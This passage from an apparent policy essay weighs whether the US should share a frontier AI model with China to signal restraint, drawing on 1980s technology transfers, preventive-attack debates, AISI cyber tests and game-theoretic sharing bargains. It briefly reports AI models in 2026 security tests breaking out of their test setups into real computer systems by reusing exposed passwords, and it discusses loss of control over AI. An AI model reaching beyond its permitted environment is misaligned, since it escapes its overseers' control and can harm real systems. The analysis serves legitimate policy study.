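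Dual-use technology is more likely than arms transfers to have strengthened China's military. Experts told GAO that it was an important source of the military's high technology, but GAO left it out of its totals, so the small figures for arms don't rule out a larger American contribution. In 1983 the Joint Chiefs argued that helping China's economy with American technology would be a better long-term answer to the Soviet Union than sending weapons. A richer China could later pay for its own weapons.

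American transfers should be compared with what China would have had without them. Japanese and European companies were offering many of the same civilian products, as the Hitachi computer shows, and France sold China missiles and helicopters. Meijer concludes in *Trading with the Enemy* that the United States has lost much of its ability to keep military technology from China as it once did from the Soviet Union. American refusals in the 1980s would therefore have delayed China's access to technology more than prevented it. The length of that delay is uncertain, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, still describes the contribution of Western technology to China's military as under-researched.

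The critics are more convincing about the bargain itself. Washington got a counterweight to Moscow for about a decade, whereas China kept what it had learned. Sharing a frontier AI model would widen that difference, because China could copy it at once instead of spending years learning to manufacture it.

### A transfer without a common enemy

The United States and China no longer fear a third power as they once feared the Soviet Union. Haig wanted a stronger China because it would tie down more Soviet divisions. The two countries do face some common dangers today, such as terrorists using AI to attack computer networks, but these give Washington a reason to want Chinese AI to be well guarded, not more capable. That might justify sharing security methods, but hardly a frontier model.

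Reagan could also tell Congress that sales to China put pressure on Moscow, but he still faced objections from Garn and obstruction from his own military. A president who wanted to share AI with China today could not make a similar argument.

If a president did share a frontier model, though, Beijing could draw a stronger conclusion about American restraint than it could in the 1980s, because a common enemy would not explain the gift. Beijing would still have to consider other motives, such as profit, which was one of the aims in 1983 and is an obvious reason to sell China chips today. A large transfer that earned little money and left China less dependent on American suppliers would be hard to explain by either profit or a common enemy.

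Washington would also have to deliver the AI it offered. In 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced arms sales to China while the country was still waiting for a scanner it had ordered two years earlier, and Beijing paid more attention to the overdue scanner than to the announcement. A president who wanted Chinese officials to believe an offer of AI should get the developer's consent and the export licence before announcing it.

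## Is the reassurance worth the added risk of catastrophe?

If Washington gives Beijing a frontier model and Beijing takes this as a sign of restraint, war between them may become less likely. But two governments would then have the model instead of one, and thieves could steal it from either. Whether the leading power should share its model depends on how the reduced risk of war compares with these added risks.

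The main gain is that the rival is less likely to take preventive action. A calmer rival might also develop AI less recklessly. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing takes time and money away from safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. A rival that no longer expected domination could test its models for longer before using them. Both gains are larger if the danger was serious to begin with, and researchers disagree about whether it was.

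### How likely is preventive action?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to answer any bid for AI dominance with sabotage. A rival could disrupt a model's training with a covert cyber-attack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. They think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers already deter one another, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival has reason to act whether the leader would control superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) or lose control of it. Evidence of restraint would not ease the fear of lost control, since a well-meaning government could lose control too.

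Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this, as supporters of a race believe, then a rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its existence. The rival would have options between submission and all-out war. It might judge that a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons could end the leader's advantage without provoking full retaliation, because the leader would also want to avoid a nuclear war.

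Burdette and Demelash consider preventive attack improbable in their RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Rendall and colleagues drew on that paper for the doubts, described earlier, about attacking a nuclear power. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by another RAND researcher, adds practical reasons why an attack is unlikely. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

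In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon doubts that a rival falling behind in AI would need to attack. He argues that even with very advanced AI, an attacker could not reliably destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear forces in one blow, because it could never rehearse the operation under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems offline. If so, the rival could still deter an invasion. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail might still attack.

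The sceptics' reasons for doubting an attack apply mainly to open war. A saboteur who wants to ruin one training run doesn't need to hit hundreds of targets, and Mueller notes that the victim of a cyber-attack or an assassination may not be able to prove who did it. So covert sabotage seems much more likely than open attack, though it would do less harm and might only delay the leader. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 shows that data centres are now military targets, but Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

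A transfer could also make an attack more likely by showing the recipient how powerful AI has become. The newsletter Import AI, discussing RAND's research, concluded that the AI race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". It described a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, since warning officials about the technology might also make them more willing to attack. A Chinese official who had dismissed superintelligence as science fiction might reconsider after using the best American model for a week.

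Katzke and Futerman accept that a rival has no reason to attack if it doesn't understand the stakes. They also make exceptions for a secret project and for a rival that believes it can win the race itself. A large transfer of AI capability could convince the recipient that it can win, which would make it less likely to attack, but only by giving it more reason to race.

### What a frontier transfer would hand over

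The best recent evidence of what a frontier model can do to an opponent is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. It describes tests on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. Unlike most such networks, Zero Energy has no weaknesses planted for the attacker to find, and its designers reviewed its security as a careful company would.

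OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168 per run. As recently as April, the best model was Claude Mythos Preview, the first to finish an attack on a smaller, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the attack's 32 steps, according to AISI.

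The December tests made the attack easier than it would be in real life. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to hack, so its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't describe the products the public can use.

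They do describe what the recipient of a transfer would have, since a government with the weights could soon remove the safeguards. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems on its own, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. The institute said its results support that rating for both models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such models change the risks for every organisation.

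China already has skilled hackers, so the model would mostly let it attack more targets at once. At $168 each, 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million, although many would fail against actively defended networks. The targets could include the leading country's own hospitals and power stations. But a government has reasons to hold back, because the victim could retaliate and would certainly stop sharing.

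The recipient could also benefit by using the model to find and fix flaws in its own networks, but attackers may gain sooner. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, believes defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

The recipient might also cause an accident. According to Martin, several security tests went wrong in the summer of 2026, when AI models built by OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic entered real computer systems instead of staying inside the tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. A recipient with less experience of such models could easily let the same thing happen.

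### Onward leakage

A terrorist group is much harder to deter than a government. Suppose thieves have a 30 per cent chance each year of stealing the model from the leader, and the same chance of stealing it from the recipient. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 51 per cent. If the recipient's security is worse and thieves have a 60 per cent chance there, the chance of at least one theft rises to 72 per cent.

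Fearon considers the spread of advanced AI capabilities a greater danger than war between the great powers, because they could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to protect model weights from terrorists, whatever the states do to deter each other. On both views, even if sharing AI capabilities with a rival made war less likely, it might still leave the world in more danger.

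The models already in circulation have had modest effects so far. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. But the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker lacked. A leaked frontier model would be more worrying, because the Astra models found vulnerabilities that nobody had planted.

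Supporters of sharing can argue that the capability would spread anyway, so a transfer only brings the danger forward. Suppose free circulation of a certain model would bring a 1.2 per cent chance of catastrophe a year, and a similar model will circulate in four months anyway. Releasing the model now would then add about 0.4 percentage points of risk. The added risk could be higher, since defenders need those four months to repair the flaws such a model can find. It could also be much lower, because the model would go to one government rather than being published.

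This answer helps the leader least when a signal would be most convincing, because sharing something that is about to leak adds the least danger but is also the weakest evidence of restraint. The Astra models also may not leak soon. When AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged in hacking, it warned that the result doesn't predict whether they will match the most recent jumps.

### A shorter lead

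A leader that is well ahead can stop to check whether its AI is safe without losing its lead. Rendall and colleagues discuss a version of this argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A leader eight months ahead could pause for six months to work on safety and still be in front. If sharing capability with its rival had cut that lead to three months, the same pause would put it behind.

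The lead protects people only if the leader would use it for safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has talked of AI dominance and shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. American companies also race each other, so a lead over China doesn't give any of them time to pause unless the government makes them all pause. If there is only a one in five chance that the leader would use its lead for safety, losing that lead does only a fifth of the damage one would expect from Aschenbrenner's argument.

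A narrow lead may also do harm because it gives both states a good chance of coming first, which tempts them to take risks. A transfer that narrows the lead could therefore reduce the fear that drives a race while raising the hope of winning it.

### A bargain over a dangerous technology

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a kind of sharing that leaves the leader ahead. The leader shares some of its ordinary discoveries, and in return the state that is behind, which they call the laggard, stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. They named the paper after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

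In the model, each state chooses in every period whether to do research. Research lowers a state's payoff by 1 and may produce a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that hurts both states. Each discovery yields a benefit in every later period. The states split the benefit of discoveries they both know, and the leader keeps all the benefit of those only it knows. At some unknown point, the next discovery turns out to be "transformative AI". The state that reaches it first gains in every later period, and the other loses.

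Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it shares one older discovery, so its lead never changes. It doesn't share the last discovery, which brings transformative AI. If either state breaks the agreement, both resume racing permanently.

In Stafford and Trager's main example, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period. Suppose the leader has 11 discoveries and the laggard has 8. If the leader shares one, its benefit falls by 0.45 per period, from 6.3 to 5.85, and the laggard's rises by the same amount, from 3.6 to 4.05. In return, the leader faces no competitor for transformative AI and avoids the laggard's accidents, which would otherwise harm each state by an average of 0.25 per period. The laggard saves its research costs but gives up its chance of developing transformative AI first.

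Whether both states keep to the bargain depends on the size of the lead.

| Leader's lead, in discoveries | Does the laggard prefer the deal? | Does the leader prefer the deal? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, it might still win | Yes | Race |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Deal |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, it will probably win anyway | Race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would keep doing research however far behind it was. If discoveries are worth less, a large lead can prevent a race by itself, because the laggard gives up or the leader shares just to avoid more accidents. If they are worth too much, no lead makes a deal possible. AI is already so useful commercially that this last case can't be ruled out.

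Surprisingly, higher stakes can help the two sides reach a deal. In Stafford and Trager's example, the loser of the race suffers a loss of 4 per period. If that loss were only 1, the laggard would accept a deal at any distance, but the leader never would, because losing would not be bad enough to make it share.

The sharing agreement enforces itself because the laggard stays close enough to the leader that its threat to resume the race remains credible. Paying the laggard to stay out often fails because the leader's advantage would grow during the payments until the leader no longer needed to make them. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money and keep racing. Payments do work for some parameter values in the model, including some where sharing doesn't.

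Stafford and Trager also find that a deal can survive without inspection. If the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, the laggard may still prefer to comply when transformative AI is far off or accidents are very damaging. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can promise to share one at regular intervals. This arrangement can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell whether a leader that shares nothing has made no recent discoveries or is hiding them.

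Their historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared. But the historian Dane Swango denies that the United States meant the treaty as a trade of civilian technology for restraint, and some studies have found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

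The bargain would do little to reassure a rival that fears domination. In the model, the laggard accepts that the leader will reach transformative AI first, and the game ends there. It agrees because it would probably lose the race anyway. The model leaves out war and sabotage, so the laggard can stop the leader only by overtaking it. A rival that could sabotage the leader's data centres might well prefer that to conceding.

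The model also omits the main danger of sharing an AI system like GPT-6.2 Astra, which is its use in deliberate attacks. Stafford and Trager assume that shared discoveries are safe for the laggard to use because the leader has already tested them. That is reasonable for accidents but not for attacks. The table would also be hard to apply to real countries, because nobody knows whether a four-month lead amounts to one discovery or three.

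### A break-even calculation

The leader should share if the expected harm from war falls by more than the expected harm from other catastrophes rises. Suppose that a transfer lowers the chance of war from w₀ to w₁ and raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by x. If W is the harm done by the war and C the harm done by the catastrophe, sharing pays only if

x < (w₀ − w₁) × W / C

Suppose the war and the catastrophe would be equally bad, and sharing cuts the chance of war from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Sharing is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than half a percentage point. The table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are illustrative, since there have been no wars over AI from which to estimate them.

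| Assumption | Chance of war without and with sharing | Harm of catastrophe compared with war | Largest added risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2% and 1.5% | Equal | 0.5 points |
| Preventive war is very unlikely | 0.2% and 0.15% | Equal | 0.05 points |
| Preventive war is quite likely | 10% and 7.5% | Equal | 2.5 points |
| The rival is barely reassured | 2% and 1.9% | Equal | 0.1 points |
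| The catastrophe is far worse than war | 2% and 1.5% | Ten times as bad | 0.05 points |
| The catastrophe is milder than war | 2% and 1.5% | Half as bad | 1 point |

The disagreement about preventive war therefore greatly affects how much risk is acceptable. Sharing cuts the chance of war by a quarter in each of the first three rows, but the acceptable risk in the third is 50 times that in the second. Someone who agrees with Burdette and Demelash should want a transfer to be almost perfectly safe, whereas someone who agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues might accept a considerable risk.

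"Catastrophe" also covers events that differ greatly in severity. An attack that shut down a country's hospitals for a month would be far less bad than a nuclear war. AI that escaped human control might kill everyone, which a nuclear war probably would not. Suppose a transfer adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a cyber disaster a tenth as bad as nuclear war, and 0.1 points to the chance of losing control of AI, which would be ten times as bad as nuclear war. The added cyber risk is then equivalent to a 0.1-point increase in the chance of nuclear war, and the added risk of losing control is equivalent to a 1-point increase. The total of 1.1 points is more than twice what the starting case allows, and most of it comes from the less likely event.

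The result could reverse if the reassured recipient slows down enough to offset most of the added danger. If the chance of losing control then rises by only 0.02 percentage points, the total falls to 0.3 and the transfer is worth making. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point changes the answer, and nobody can estimate the chance of losing control that precisely.

A leader can't settle the question by calculation, but some transfers are clearly worse bets than others. Giving away the weights of a model that can break into well-protected networks adds an obvious danger and can't be undone. It would be hard to justify unless the leader had specific reason to think an attack was coming.

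### When a careful leader refuses

The risk of catastrophe also changes what the recipient can learn from a transfer. In the earlier worked example, a leader that shared all of its capability lost k = 10 in addition to its chance of dominance, and it lost 20 from preventive action. Suppose either type of leader would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. Then k rises by 10 for each percentage point that a complete transfer adds to the chance of catastrophe, and smaller transfers add proportionally less.

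If a complete transfer adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, k is 60. A restrained leader will then share at most a third of its chance of dominance, while a hegemony-seeking leader will share up to 0.31, so only transfers between those two limits distinguish them. If a complete transfer adds 6 points, no transfer does. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, an added risk of only 0.6 points has the same effect.

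When sharing adds too much risk of catastrophe, even a restrained leader refuses any transfer large enough to prove its restraint, so its rival can't treat a refusal as evidence that it wants to dominate. Refusals were already weak evidence because opposition from Congress or the companies could also cause them, and the danger makes them weaker. Even if one restrained leader in twenty would share, and no hegemony-seeking leader would, a rival that saw a 50 per cent chance that the leader seeks hegemony should raise its estimate only to about 51 per cent after a refusal.

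A leading state that seeks hegemony can use the risk of catastrophe as an excuse, saying it would gladly share its model if the model were less dangerous. Its rival could check whether the state acts as if it believes this. A government that really feared the model would also restrict its own use of it, and might slow the development of the next one. Its claim would be much less convincing if it were using the model to design weapons.

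An offer to share also becomes harder to interpret. Among restrained leaders, those who still wanted to share would tend to be the ones who didn't take the danger seriously. The recipient might conclude that the leader was friendly but careless, which would hardly reassure anyone who feared the leader would lose control of its AI.

### Reassurance that transfers no capability

A transfer also has to improve on the alternatives. Suppose other measures could lower the chance of war from 2 per cent to 1.7 per cent without adding any risk, and a transfer on top of them would lower it to 1.5 per cent. The transfer then lowers the chance of war by only 0.2 percentage points. If war and catastrophe would be equally harmful, the transfer is worth making only if it adds less than 0.2 points to the chance of catastrophe, rather than the 0.5 points that would be the limit without the other measures.

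Mueller lists transparency and technology sharing as ways to make the present situation more attractive to a rival than an attack. He also considers protecting the leader's facilities so that an attack would probably fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. This approach doesn't depend on trust, but a rival might see well-protected data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance, much as one state's defensive tanks alarm its neighbour.

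Hendrycks and colleagues would rather keep the leader vulnerable to sabotage. Their proposals include making data centres more transparent to rivals, building them far from cities and agreeing in advance how a confrontation would escalate. A rival that knew it could still stop the leader next year would have less reason to attack now. Accepting this vulnerability would also be evidence of restraint, since a leader seeking hegemony would be reluctant to do so. But the rival might sabotage even a restrained leader in a crisis. The arrangement also wouldn't reassure the rival if the RAND sceptics are right that such attacks wouldn't work.

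Katzke and Futerman propose a mutually verifiable agreement not to build superintelligence. They think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, are less hopeful. They argue that military and civilian AI are often identical in function, so inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies first agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable.

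Sharing safety research is a more modest step and could start sooner. Rendall and colleagues think it might succeed even if other efforts fail, because it would make whichever country first builds superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. Sharing this research would be weak evidence of restraint, since a leader seeking hegemony also has reason to want its rival's AI under control. But it could lower the chance of catastrophe even if the rival learned nothing about the leader's intentions. Some methods for making models more reliable also make them more useful, so the leader would still have to choose carefully what to share.
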